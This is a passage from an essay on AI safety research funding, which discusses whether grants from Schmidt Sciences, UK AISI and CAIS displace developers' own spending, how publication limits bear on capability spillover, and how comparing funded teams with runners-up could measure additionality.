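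Schmidt Sciences' first programme was aimed closer to developers' own concerns. Its head, Michael Belinsky, told Observer that he wanted to solve the problems of systems people use today. Daniel Kang, a grantee who studies whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, hoped that the major developers would test their models with his laboratory's work. If they use it instead of building their own tests, his grant has displaced some of their spending. They might still test more thoroughly than before, and the public would get a test that the companies didn't write.

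The remaining safeguard is restricted publication, which none of the five programmes uses as a general rule against spillover. UK AISI decides on limits case by case, and the reason it gives is that for-profit recipients may sell shares to venture capital investors, who may want to protect commercial information. The American tax proposal instead requires companies to publish, except for details that would threaten security.

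Secrecy would also work poorly against capability spillover, because a safety method helps only if developers learn about it, and they are best able to turn it into a capability gain. Sharing a paper with five companies but not the public would protect against little except its use by smaller competitors. It makes more sense to withhold an unexpected by-product that the safety result doesn't depend on, such as a faster way to train models. UK AISI receives a licence to use and pass on whatever its grantees invent, so it could share a safety method with developers while the grantee held back the by-product.

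### Nobody has compared winners with runners-up

None of the five programmes appears to have an evaluation that compares recipients with similar researchers who missed out. UK AISI asks each project for a final report and checks it against the agreed outcomes. Schmidt Sciences reads yearly reports, and CAIS asks users to acknowledge the cluster in their papers and keeps a public list of those papers. These records show what recipients produced with the support, but not how much of that work they would have done anyway.

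The Alignment Project already has a comparison group for its funded teams. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 teams with a worked-out plan and no grant. UK AISI could ask those teams a year later whether they had gone ahead with other money. If 30 of the 41 had, the fund's weaker winners would probably have gone ahead without it too, whereas if only five had, most of the weaker winners' work was additional. The estimate would be rough with 41 teams, since a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, but funders would still know far more than they do now. Future rounds would add more teams.

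By September 2025, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. CAIS could run a different test by comparing the safety publications of researchers who could no longer apply, before and after the change. If their output barely fell, the free compute had mostly replaced chips they could have obtained elsewhere.

Either study would measure additionality among the researchers who receive the money, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic hired fewer safety researchers because the funded work existed. They would miss this effect because developers can read the winners' papers whatever happens to the runners-up. To detect it, a funder would have to ask developers, before announcing a programme, what they planned to spend on the same problems, then check two years later whether they had spent it.
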